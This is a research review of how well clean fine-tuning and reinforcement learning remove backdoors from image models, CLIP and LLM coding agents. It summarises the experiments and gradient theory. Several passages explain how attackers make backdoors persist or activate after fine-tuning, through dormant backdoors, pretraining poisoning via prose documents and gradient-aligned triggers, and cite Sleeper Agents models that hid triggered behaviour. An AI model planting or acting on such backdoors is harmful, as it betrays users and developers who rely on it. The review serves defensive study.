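Zhu and colleagues compared FT-SAM with ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, using 5% of the clean training images. Both methods ran for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 with a batch size of 256. The table gives results in percent for six of the ten attacks and the average over all ten.

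| Attack | ASR before | ASR, ordinary | ASR, FT-SAM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 90.3 | 92.2 |
| Trojan | 100.0 | 35.5 | 4.1 | 92.6 | 92.8 |
| Inputaware | 98.4 | 65.9 | 1.1 | 93.0 | 93.8 |
| Blended | 97.7 | 82.2 | 4.9 | 92.5 | 92.4 |
| SSBA | 97.1 | 90.0 | 2.8 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| LF | 99.1 | 93.9 | 3.8 | 92.4 | 91.1 |
| Average of ten | 95.7 | 38.8 | 2.5 | 91.8 | 92.1 |

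FT-SAM reduced the ASR to below 5% for every attack, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was largest for the backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened.

These experiments also suggest that the cumulative learning rate isn't the only thing that determines whether a backdoor survives. Ordinary fine-tuning on 10% of the clean images took about 2,000 updates and left Blended with an ASR of 77.2%. FT-SAM on 1% of the images took about 200 updates at the same learning rate, so its cumulative learning rate was a tenth as large, but it left an ASR of only 3.0%. However, FT-SAM also reduced clean accuracy to 90.8%.

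Gradient measurements help explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues found that, in the network's last convolutional layer, ordinary fine-tuning produced very small gradients of about the same size for all neurons. FT-SAM produced much larger gradients, especially for the neurons most involved in the backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the size of the neurons' weights, while FT-SAM clearly shrank them, most of all in the neurons most involved in the backdoor.

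Larger gradients also mean larger steps, so two methods with the same nominal learning rate moved the weights by different distances. Ordinary fine-tuning at a higher rate might gain some of FT-SAM's advantage. Sha and colleagues' results suggest that it would lose more accuracy than FT-SAM, since their schedule left the Blended model at 88.1% accuracy with 10% of the CIFAR-10 images. With the same share of images and the same type of network, FT-SAM reduced Blended's ASR to 3.9% and kept accuracy at 92.5%. A direct test would tune the learning rate separately for each method.

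FT-SAM reduced accuracy more on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. Averaged over eight attacks, the ASR was 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.2% after FT-SAM, but FT-SAM lowered accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%. Against the Inputaware attack, FT-SAM had lower accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning (52.7% versus 57.9%) without a lower ASR (1.0% versus 0.7%).

The user also has to choose ρ. Zhu and colleagues set it to 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for Tiny ImageNet, and found that small values could leave part of the stronger backdoors in place. They say the method isn't very sensitive to ρ, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the value was large enough.

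The average of 38.8% for ordinary fine-tuning is less reliable than it looks. For the Trojan attack, the ASR after ordinary fine-tuning was 99.6% with 10% of the clean images, 35.5% with 5% and 99.7% with 1%. Going from 5% to 10% of the images should not make removal so much worse, so the 35.5% result is probably largely due to chance. If it had also been near 100%, the average would have been about 45%.

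*TARE* (2026), a study of how researchers measure the downsides of backdoor defences, found a much larger discrepancy. It used BackdoorBench, the collection of attacks and defences whose default settings Zhu and colleagues had followed. After the same fine-tuning, average ASR was 1.5% in BackdoorBench's backdoored models and 36.9% in models that the *TARE* researchers had backdoored themselves.

They traced one failure in their own tests to the learning rate. A defence called NAD fine-tunes one copy of the model, the teacher, and then uses it to guide the fine-tuning of another. NAD removed none of 14 backdoors when the teacher's learning rate left the backdoor intact, but removed 13 when the teacher had lost the backdoor.

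## Why does clean training erase some backdoors and spare others?

Clean training data contains no triggers, so training on it can weaken a backdoor only by changing weights that the backdoor also uses. To calculate the effect of a single update, we need two losses. The clean loss measures errors on the user's examples. The backdoor loss measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's answer on triggered inputs, so it is close to zero while the backdoor works.

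For a small change in the weights, any loss changes by approximately

change in loss ≈ gradient of that loss · change in the weights

The dot is the inner product: multiply the two numbers for each weight, then add up the products. A clean update changes the weights by −η × clean gradient, where η is the learning rate. For the backdoor loss, this gives

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × (backdoor gradient · clean gradient)

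This is the first-order part of the formula that Kurita and colleagues used to design RIPPLe. Zhan and colleagues applied it to a coding agent in 2026.

Suppose a model has two weights, the backdoor gradient is (1, −2) and the learning rate is 0.01. If the clean gradient is (0.5, 0.5), the inner product is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The backdoor loss rises by 0.005, so the update weakens the backdoor. If the clean gradient is (0.5, −0.5), the inner product is 1.5 and the backdoor loss falls by 0.015, so training on clean examples strengthens the backdoor. If the clean gradient is (1, 0.5), the inner product is 1 − 1 = 0 and the update has no effect on the backdoor loss to first order.

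### Rare trigger words

A weight adds nothing to the inner product if either of its gradients is zero. The embedding of a rare trigger word such as "cf" gets a zero gradient from any batch that doesn't contain the word. Kurita and colleagues chose triggers that occur fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books.

The rest of the backdoor is less protected. It needs the layers above the embeddings to turn the embedding of "cf" into the label "positive", and those layers also process ordinary words, so they receive gradients during clean training. This may be why a higher learning rate could weaken but not remove RIPPLES, the attack that edits the embeddings directly.

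Shen and colleagues found that their trigger "the" still worked after fine-tuning on clean reviews in which the word occurred more than 40,000 times. Kurita and colleagues had also expected fine-tuning to overwrite a backdoor with such a common trigger. Frequent exposure to the trigger word ensures that its embedding receives gradients, but those gradients need not oppose the backdoor.

### Gradients at right angles

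Clean training can also miss a backdoor when both gradients are large, if they are close to perpendicular. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an earlier finding that the gradients of the clean task and the backdoor tend to be orthogonal, so that their inner product is near zero. (This is a different team from the one behind FT-SAM.) They use a linear approximation of a neural network, in which the gradient of the output for each input stays fixed throughout training:

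change in the output for a triggered input = gradient of that output · total change in the weights

If clean training moves the weights only at right angles to this gradient, the output for triggered inputs does not change, however many updates the user makes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that completely removing the backdoor requires training that directly opposes the attacker's change without affecting the clean task. Ordinary clean examples do not provide such training, so Zhu and colleagues create artificial examples that act like triggered ones and train the model to label them correctly.

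They add that the angle is well below 90 degrees for some attacks, so by the first-order formula, clean training should tend to support the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) makes this argument for language models and suggests that a user's fine-tuning could even make a backdoor more effective. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which studies models that match images to text, derives a bound showing that a single clean update does not reduce the attack success rate (ASR) if the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough.

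The condition on the learning rate is there because the first-order formula leaves out a term that grows with the square of the rate. With that term, the formula becomes

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η × a + ½ × η² × b

Here a is the inner product, and b describes how strongly the backdoor loss curves upwards along the clean gradient. If a = 0.5 and b = 100, an update at a learning rate of 0.005 lowers the backdoor loss by 0.00125, which strengthens the backdoor. At a rate of 0.02, the same clean gradient raises the loss by 0.01 and weakens the backdoor.

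For a thoroughly trained backdoor, the second term may matter more than the first. The backdoor's loss is close to zero, so it has almost no gradient of its own and a is tiny whatever the angle. The damage from one update then depends largely on the step size.

### An illustration with two directions

Over many updates, what matters is how strongly the clean loss opposes the backdoor. Suppose the weights can move in only two directions:

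clean loss = ½ × 100 × (clean component)² + ½ × 0.1 × (backdoor component)²

The clean component is the remaining error on the user's task, and the backdoor component is how far the attacker moved the weights to plant the backdoor. Their curvatures, 100 and 0.1, are how fast the gradient grows with distance. The backdoor hardly harms the user's task, so its gradient is a thousand times smaller at the same distance. Each update with learning rate η multiplies the clean component by 1 − 100η and the backdoor component by 1 − 0.1η.

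| Learning rate | Clean component multiplied by | Backdoor component left after 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 37% |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 15% |
| 0.021 | −1.1 | training diverges |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the clean component falls below 1% of its starting value after 44 updates, while 99.6% of the backdoor component remains. A user who watched only the clean loss would conclude that training had finished. Higher rates remove more of the backdoor, but above 0.02 each update overshoots the minimum by more than the previous error, so training diverges. In this model, removal is therefore fastest just below 0.02.

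However, this model's predictions depend almost entirely on the cumulative learning rate, so 19,000 updates at 0.001 also leave 15% of the backdoor component. The model therefore cannot explain the batch-size result in BERT, where a learning rate 2.5 times higher weakened the backdoor but four times as many updates barely did.

A loss with several valleys of different curvature could explain why clean training erases only some backdoors. Under plain gradient descent, a valley is stable only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by its curvature. A model in a valley with curvature 60 would stay there at a learning rate of 0.03, however long the training lasted, but would leave at 0.04. If the backdoored BERT was in such a valley, the backdoor's survival would depend far more on the learning rate than on the number of steps. This is a conjecture, since Kurita and colleagues did not measure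 the curvature and Adam changes the stability limit.

### A theorem for convex losses

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also derive how the poisoning rate affects their guarantee that enough clean training removes a backdoor. They assume that the attacker's model minimises a mixture of two losses, where α is the poisoning rate:

mixed loss = α × backdoor loss + (1 − α) × clean loss

Both losses must be strongly convex, so each curves upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. The distance between the poisoned model and the best clean model is then limited:

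distance ≤ α × G / (α × σ₁ + (1 − α) × σ₂)

G is the length of the backdoor gradient at the best clean model, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the minimum curvatures of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If both curvatures are 1, the limit is α × G, so raising the poisoning rate α from 5% to 10% doubles the limit.

The number of updates that guarantees a given closeness to the best clean model grows with the poisoning rate. This result assumes that the user fine-tunes with SGD on clean data from the original distribution, with a learning rate of 1 / (σ₂ × t) at update t.

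This learning rate would be unusable in many real models. The two-direction illustration has a minimum curvature of 0.1, so the schedule would start at a rate of 10, which is 500 times the rate at which training diverges. The theorem also assumes that the weights stay within a fixed bound, which rules out divergence.

The larger gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem requires convexity, whereas a deep network can have a low clean loss with its backdoor intact. In the illustration, this is like setting the curvature to zero instead of 0.1, which lets the backdoor component survive any number of updates at any learning rate. The theorem also describes distances between weights, not the ASR, and it doesn't cover data that drift over time, like those in the experiments of Li, Bhagoji and colleagues.

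### Poisoning rates that are too high or too low

The theorem suggests that a higher poisoning rate should make a backdoor last longer. In experiments by Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, backdoors did survive more rounds of clean fine-tuning as the poisoning rate rose from zero, but only up to a point. At higher rates they survived fewer rounds, and at the highest rates survival fell to zero for all three attacks on both datasets. These results do not contradict the theorem, which only limits how long removal can take. However, the theorem does not explain the decline, and Li, Bhagoji and colleagues leave its cause open.

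In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) also found that some backdoors were easier to remove when the attacker had poisoned more of the data. They planted four types of backdoor in ResNet-18 by poisoning between 0.5% and 20% of CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned on clean images at learning rates of 0.01 to 0.03. Ordinary fine-tuning worked well against BadNets, Blended and SSBA when at least 10% of the data was poisoned, but failed at 5% and below. It still worked at 5% against the fourth attack, Label-Consistent, which poisons only images that already belong to the target class.

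The table shows the ASR in percent at the two lowest poisoning rates. The last column shows a variant in which Min and colleagues replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it and trained only the layers below.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random, frozen last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100 | 99.8 | 3.2 |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100 | 99.1 | 7.4 |
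| Blended | 1% | 98.1 | 82.4 | 8.5 |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.5 | 76.0 | 6.5 |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.5 | 30.2 | 5.6 |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.2 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| Label-Consistent | 1% | 99.2 | 94.8 | 65.0 |
| Label-Consistent | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 22.2 |

They explain this by the network's features, the internal numbers from which the last layer computes the label. They plotted the features of a Blended model in two dimensions. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images formed a separate cluster from ordinary images of the target class, but at 1% the two groups were mixed. Clean training can break the link between a separate cluster and the attacker's label without affecting ordinary images. When the groups are mixed, the same link also produces correct labels for the target class, so clean training preserves it.

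Training only the last layer is a direct test because it leaves the features unchanged. At high poisoning rates, this brought the ASR below 5% for all four attacks and lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At the two lowest rates, the average ASR was 90.9%, about the same as before training. It fell to 15.1% when the last layer was randomized and frozen, which forced the features to change because only the lower layers could correct the errors. When Min and colleagues let the randomized last layer train as well, it could adapt to the old features, and the average ASR was 52.6%.

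These results support the explanation, but a random last layer also produces large errors and so large gradients, which could weaken a backdoor whether or not its features are mixed with clean ones. The frozen version lowered average clean accuracy from 94.7% to 91.8%. The plots show only one attack, and such two-dimensional plots can distort distances.

Mixed features could also explain the rise and fall that Li, Bhagoji and colleagues observed. At very low poisoning rates, a backdoor may be weak from the start, like the SSBA backdoor, which had an ASR of only 50.2%. At somewhat higher rates, it is strong but still mixed with clean features, so it survives. At high rates, it has its own features and is easier to remove. Neither team tested this combined explanation.

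The poisoning rate alone does not determine the outcome either. Sha and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack, and the ASR was still 97.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Min and colleagues removed Blended backdoors at the same poisoning rate, but they used learning rates at least ten times higher.

### Visible triggers and longer poisoning

Backdoors with more visible triggers lasted longer in tests by Li, Bhagoji and colleagues. They survived longer when the researchers enlarged the BadNets patch, made the Blended picture less transparent or warped the WaNet images more strongly. WaNet, the least visible of the three attacks, survived for the shortest time. An attacker who wants a more durable backdoor therefore has to accept a greater risk that someone notices the poisoned images.

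Backdoors also usually lasted longer if the attacker poisoned the original training data instead of the data for a later fine-tuning round. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that full training spreads the backdoor more widely through the network. The later backdoors may also have been less well trained, since the original training ran for 80 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, while a fine-tuning round lasted only five. WaNet, for example, had an initial ASR of only 80.5% when the attacker added it to the MNIST model during fine-tuning.

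Poisoning two or five rounds in a row generally made a backdoor last longer after the poisoning stopped, but not for every attack and dataset. When the user trained with a triangular learning-rate schedule that peaked at 0.5, backdoors did not survive even after repeated poisoning.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also observed that models forget backdoors faster under heavier data drift, which is consistent with the gradient calculation. Unfamiliar images produce larger clean gradients and may change their direction, so a backdoor that was nearly perpendicular to the old task may not be perpendicular to the new one.

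### Strength and compatibility in a coding agent

Zhan and colleagues tested how well the first-order formula predicts survival over thousands of updates. It contains two quantities that an attacker can influence: the backdoor loss before fine-tuning and the inner product of the gradients. They turned these into two measures:

strength = −log(backdoor loss)

compatibility = (backdoor gradient · clean gradient) / length of the backdoor gradient

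A tiny constant inside the logarithm keeps it finite. When strength rises by 1, the backdoor loss falls by a factor of about 2.7. Positive compatibility predicts that the first clean update will strengthen the backdoor, and negative compatibility predicts that the update will weaken it.

A backdoor's strength can vary greatly while the ASR stays at 100%, so an ordinary ASR test would hardly reveal the difference. The original backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter agent had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002 and means the model gave the attacker's command a probability of about 99.998%. A refined version of the backdoor had a strength of 14.3 and a loss about 30 times smaller.

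Zhan and colleagues varied strength and compatibility by training a small set of weight changes for each and adding the two sets to the same backdoored model in different proportions. They then put every variant through the same clean fine-tuning at least twice.

In the first comparison, strength varied while compatibility stayed between −0.009 and 0.008. After fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors had an ASR of 23%, and the strongest had an ASR of up to 95%. The user's data and settings were the same throughout, so this difference of more than 70 points came from the attacker's preparation alone.

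With compatibility this close to zero, the first clean update should have had almost no effect on any of these backdoors, yet the weakest lost most of their ASR. This loss must have come from later updates, after the gradients had changed, or from the terms that the first-order formula omits. A stronger backdoor probably survives because it can weaken more before the attacker's command stops being the most likely output.

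In two further comparisons, strength stayed nearly constant (12.8 to 13.0 in one, 14.5 to 14.8 in the other) while compatibility varied. ASR after fine-tuning generally rose with compatibility, but not at every step.

Zhan and colleagues caution that both measures depend on the same weights, so they could hold one only roughly constant while varying the other. The comparisons also come from an earlier version of the study, in which 470 of the recorded task attempts used to train the attacker's weight changes also appeared in the user's data. In that version, the original backdoor had an ASR of 40% after fine-tuning, but this fell to 20% once they separated the data. The 23% and 95% can therefore be used to compare variants with each other, but not with the main results.

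In the released models, the original backdoors started with negative compatibility at all three sizes: −0.121 with three billion parameters, −0.079 with seven billion and −0.135 with 30 billion. The formula predicts that clean training weakens such backdoors, and it did. The refined backdoors started with slightly positive compatibility, such as +0.016 with seven billion parameters. The formula predicts that the first update strengthens them, but 3,000 updates of fine-tuning still weakened them, leaving an ASR of 74% in the seven-billion-parameter model.

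Compatibility alone also cannot rank backdoors by how well they survive. One seven-billion-parameter variant had a compatibility of −0.058, slightly better than the original's −0.079, but its ASR fell to zero within the first epoch. This variant was somewhat weaker, with a strength of 9.3, and it issued the attacker's command on 99% of clean inputs. A backdoor that fires without its trigger causes errors on the user's own examples, so ordinary training corrects it directly. Zhan and colleagues note that their test does not separate this effect from that of negative compatibility.

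They also adapted the method from *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, which chooses a trigger whose gradient aligns with the clean gradient. After fine-tuning, the ASR was 52%, compared with 40% for the original trigger. Alignment helped the backdoor survive, but clean training still weakened it.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning strengthens

If the inner product stays positive for long enough, a backdoor can be inactive when the user downloads the model and become active when the user fine-tunes it. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such an attack on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The attacker prepares the weights and the trigger together by simulating fine-tuning on public images, and keeps the released model behaving much like a clean one.

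The attacker used only ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The user then fine-tuned on one of five other datasets, with 16 images per class. By default the user trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The table shows the ASR in percent before and after fine-tuning.

| User's dataset | BadNets | Blended | Dormant Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
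| Caltech101 | 91.2 → 4.5 | 100 → 28.7 | 0.1 → 99.2 |
| Flowers102 | 99.5 → 20.6 | 99.9 → 32.9 | 0.1 → 99.2 |
| Food101 | 99.8 → 40.2 | 98.8 → 44.8 | 0.6 → 99.6 |
| OxfordPets | 99.4 → 57.0 | 99.0 → 86.2 | 0.1 → 99.6 |
| SUN397 | 97.9 → 63.6 | 99.2 → 64.6 | 0.2 → 99.7 |

The same clean training weakened both ordinary backdoors on every dataset but raised the dormant backdoor's attack success rate from below 1% to above 99%. Testing the downloaded model before fine-tuning would have missed the dormant backdoor. After fine-tuning, clean accuracy was within two percentage points of a never-poisoned model's on all five datasets.

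The user's settings made little difference. On Caltech101, the ASR was 99.2% at a learning rate of 0.00002, 99.5% at 0.0002 and 95.7% at 0.002. The highest rate also lowered clean accuracy by about four points. Training for 50 epochs instead of 20 gave an ASR of 99.1%, and using SGD instead of AdamW gave 100%. When the user updated all the weights, the ASR was 96.5%. Higher learning rates usually lower the ASR, and the highest rate did so here, but by far too little to serve as a defence.

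Li, Wang and colleagues do not give the trigger's success rate on a never-poisoned CLIP model after the same fine-tuning. Their trigger is a faint pattern optimised to produce the target label, and such patterns can make clean models misclassify images too, so some of the 99% might come from the pattern itself. The fine-tuning datasets were also small, so the experiments do not show whether the backdoor would survive much longer training on more varied images.

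Earlier attacks designed for fine-tuning to activate the backdoor often fail when the user updates all the weights. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on ResNet-50, an image classifier that they fine-tuned on satellite photographs in 45 classes. Latent's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 1.3% before fine-tuning to 2.3% after, which is about chance. Hibernated's rose only from 7.0% to 12.3%. The third attack was an image version of the one in *Watch your steps* (2025), which describes hidden behaviours in small language models that fine-tuning activates. In the image version, the backdoor was already active before fine-tuning, and its ASR fell from 97.3% to 22.4%.

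The attack success rate (ASR) of Jin and colleagues' own attack rose from almost zero to 87.1% under the same conditions. They attribute part of its success to teaching the model the user's kind of task together with the backdoor. During poisoning, the ASR passed 90% while accuracy on the satellite photographs was still about 20%. Copies of the model saved later had a similar ASR but higher clean accuracy, and they tended to have a higher ASR after the user's fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.54). This is consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that backdoors are harder to remove when they share features with the ordinary task.

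Learning the ordinary task was not sufficient, however. For the Hibernated attack, higher clean accuracy went with a slightly lower ASR after fine-tuning.

The attack's success also depends on how closely the user's data match what the attacker expected. Jin and colleagues prepared one backdoor for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. After the user fine-tuned on other SVHN images, the trigger changed the prediction to the attacker's label for 45.2% of images from other classes. When the user fine-tuned on MNIST's handwritten digits, which have the same ten labels, the rate was 0.04% and clean accuracy was 99.4%. The attack could also fail on the expected kind of data if the user's dataset included most of the attacker's poisoned images with their correct labels.

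## Do the same patterns hold in large language models?

Fine-tuning on clean data usually weakens backdoors in large language models too, but often doesn't remove them completely. The effect of the learning rate is much less certain, because most experiments use a single rate and compare attacks, model sizes or stages of training.

### A coding agent in two stages of training

Zhan and colleagues made the most detailed measurements, following a backdoor through both stages of post-training in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. At release, all three models issued the attacker's command on 100% of triggered inputs. The user then ran 3,000 supervised updates at a constant learning rate of 0.00005, followed by 150 reinforcement learning updates at a rate of at most 0.0000005.

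The reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model made four attempts at each programming task, and training raised the probability of attempts that scored above the group's average. An attempt scored 1 if it solved the task and 0 if it did not change the code. An unsuccessful change earned partial credit for resembling the correct one.

Supervised fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 8% in the 3B model, 20% in the 7B model and 7% in the 30B model. After reinforcement learning, the ASRs were 7%, 20% and 8%.

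The table also includes the refined backdoor, which the attacker strengthened before release, and results from an earlier version of the study that divided the data differently. Each cell gives the ASR in percent after supervised fine-tuning and then after reinforcement learning. The trigger appears at a random point in the agent's work in the main test, and at the first possible point in a second test.

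| Model and backdoor | Random position | First position |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, original | 8 → 7 | 0 → 0 |
| 7B, original | 20 → 20 | 2 → 2 |
| 30B, original | 7 → 8 | 6 → 12 |
| 3B, refined | 21 → 22 | 1 → 1 |
| 7B, refined | 74 → 76 | 34 → 42 |
| 30B, refined | 37 → 36 | 34 → 33 |
| 3B, original, earlier data | 49 → 55 | – |
| 7B, original, earlier data | 40 → 44 | 51 → 70 |
| 3B, refined, earlier data | 74 → 74 | – |
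| 7B, refined, earlier data | 80 → 81 | – |

Reinforcement learning never lowered the ASR by more than one point. Most of the changes are too small to interpret, since each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs. The rise from 51% to 70% is much less likely to be noise in the test, but the same model's ASR rose by only four points when the trigger appeared at a random position. Zhan and colleagues do not establish what caused the increases.

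The data split made a larger difference than reinforcement learning did. With the same training settings, 49% of the 3B model's attacks survived supervised fine-tuning in the earlier version and 8% in the later one. In the earlier version, the attacker's poisoned data and the user's data shared two complete task attempts, so direct reuse of examples explains little of the gap. But that version did not keep the programming tasks separate, so the attacker may have trained the agent on some of the test tasks. After fine-tuning, a backdoor may still work on familiar tasks but fail on new ones.

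Another limitation is that planting the backdoor badly damaged the 30B model. The share of tasks it solved in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the user's training reduced it further, to 4.7%. The results therefore do not show how a backdoor would fare in a 30B agent that still did its job well.

### How little training the reinforcement learning contained

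The cumulative learning rates of the two stages differ enormously:

supervised fine-tuning: 3,000 × 0.00005 = 0.15

reinforcement learning: at most 150 × 0.0000005 = 0.000075

The cumulative learning rate was at least 2,000 times as high in the supervised stage as in reinforcement learning. The true ratio is higher, because the rate in reinforcement learning rose during the first five updates and then declined. If the decline ended at update 150, the cumulative rate in reinforcement learning was about 0.00004. Its upper limit, 0.000075, equals the cumulative rate of one and a half supervised updates.

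Both stages used AdamW, so a weight of 0.02 could change by at most about 0.4% during all of reinforcement learning. A change that small could easily leave a backdoor intact, whatever the training method.

The low learning rate is consistent with the backdoor surviving, but that does not show it was the cause. Even this small amount of training coincided with a 19-point rise in one test, so the total amount of training is a poor guide to how much the behaviour can change. Reinforcement learning also differs from the supervised stage because the model trains on its own attempts at clean tasks, which already resemble its normal output. If all four attempts at a task receive the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

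Changes in ordinary performance do not settle the question either. During reinforcement learning, the number of tasks solved out of 300 rose from 20 to 27 for the 7B model with the original backdoor, stayed at 20 for the 3B model, and fell from 16 to 14 for the 30B model. These changes are small, so reinforcement learning may have had little effect on the models in general.

Repeating the reinforcement learning at several learning rates would help to separate the explanations. So would continuing supervised fine-tuning for 150 updates at a learning rate of 0.0000005. If the supervised fine-tuning also left the ASR unchanged, there would be no need for a special explanation of why reinforcement learning preserves backdoors.

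### Other evidence from reinforcement learning and safety training

*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in agents that use tools and websites. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, GRPO with an outcome-based reward improved the agents' success on ordinary tasks and left the attack success rate essentially unchanged. This result compares the same agents before and after training, so it does not show whether a higher learning rate or more data would have removed the backdoor.

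In the earlier and better-known *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave badly only when a trigger was present. In one case, the trigger made the model insert security flaws into code. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce the bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it.

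Triggered security flaws also increased slightly during reinforcement learning in one of Hubinger and colleagues' configurations. They considered two possible explanations, noise and the model's growing ability. The second could also apply to a coding agent, which may write the attacker's command correctly more often as it gets better at writing commands.

*Sleeper Agents* mainly compares types of safety training and model sizes. These comparisons don't show how backdoor survival depends on the learning rate or the amount of clean data. None of the reinforcement-learning results described here compares different learning rates.

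### Backdoors that enter during pretraining

An attacker can also plant a backdoor during pretraining, by placing poisoned documents on websites where developers collect text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then used clean training to make them helpful and harmless chatbots. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers.

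With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of the four attacks persisted measurably. An attack that makes the model produce gibberish persisted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. However, a backdoor can persist measurably even after losing most of its effect. The comparisons cover only attacks, model sizes and poisoning rates, so the effects of the learning rate and the amount of clean training remain unknown.

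Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended this to agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), 0.1% of them poisoned. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, all with clean data, to produce an agent that works through a command line. The backdoor makes the agent download and run the attacker's program.

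Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each triggered request and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the attacker's command. The table gives these success rates in percent for the 4-billion-parameter model. One trigger was a file path containing the name "anthropic", which could occur in ordinary work, and the other was a string of rare characters.

| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO |
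|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

These rates are not comparable with those of Zhan and colleagues, who gave their agent one attempt per input. A success rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts requires an average rate of only about 8% per attempt, although the actual average could be much higher. The rate over 32 attempts can also stay nearly the same when the rate per attempt falls sharply. For example, if the agent issued the command in 90% of attempts on nine tenths of the requests and never on the rest, and training lowered the 90% to 30%, the success rate over 32 attempts would remain about 90%.

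Supervised fine-tuning raised the backdoor's success rate in these experiments. The pretrained model had not yet learned the test's chat format, so the backdoor had little chance to appear. The rise is therefore not evidence that clean fine-tuning strengthened the association between the trigger and the command.

The way the poisoned documents expressed the backdoor affected its success rate far more than DPO or GRPO did. After GRPO, the success rate was 92.7% when the documents stated in ordinary prose that a certain path calls for the command, but 3.2% when they showed imitation chats in which an assistant issued the command. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chats easily overwrite a pattern learned from other chats but don't correct a false belief learned from prose. They did not test this directly.

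The success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Zhan and colleagues found no steady trend with size, though their 30-billion-parameter model also differed from the other two in design. Neither study varied the learning rate of the clean training, and Hu and colleagues did not compare different amounts of clean post-training data.

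### Clean data during and after poisoning

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of clean text. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that triggers gibberish output in all of them. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the backdoor was about equally effective in both.

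Researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack success rate (ASR).

These experiments mostly measure how much poison it takes to plant a backdoor, so they are weak evidence about whether more clean data weakens one. Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned examples through the training data, so the model kept encountering new ones. Only the stretch after the last poisoned document tests removal, and with 250 documents placed at random among 260 billion tokens, that stretch averages only about a billion tokens.

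In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they stopped the poisoning and continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 updates. Pythia's batches contain about two million tokens, so this amounts to roughly 3.5 billion tokens.

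The ASR fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed the poisoned and clean examples earlier. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 updates, so comparing the two at a single point could give the wrong idea of which is more persistent. Because they tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

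These curves show the effect of more clean training, but because each further update also brings new text, they cannot separate the effect of more updates from that of more data. Zhan and colleagues' continuation on fresh attempts began to separate the two. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate in experiments where the fine-tuning data contained the poison, but not in the clean continuation of Pythia. They also did not test whether the backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training.

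### Ordinary backdoors under clean fine-tuning

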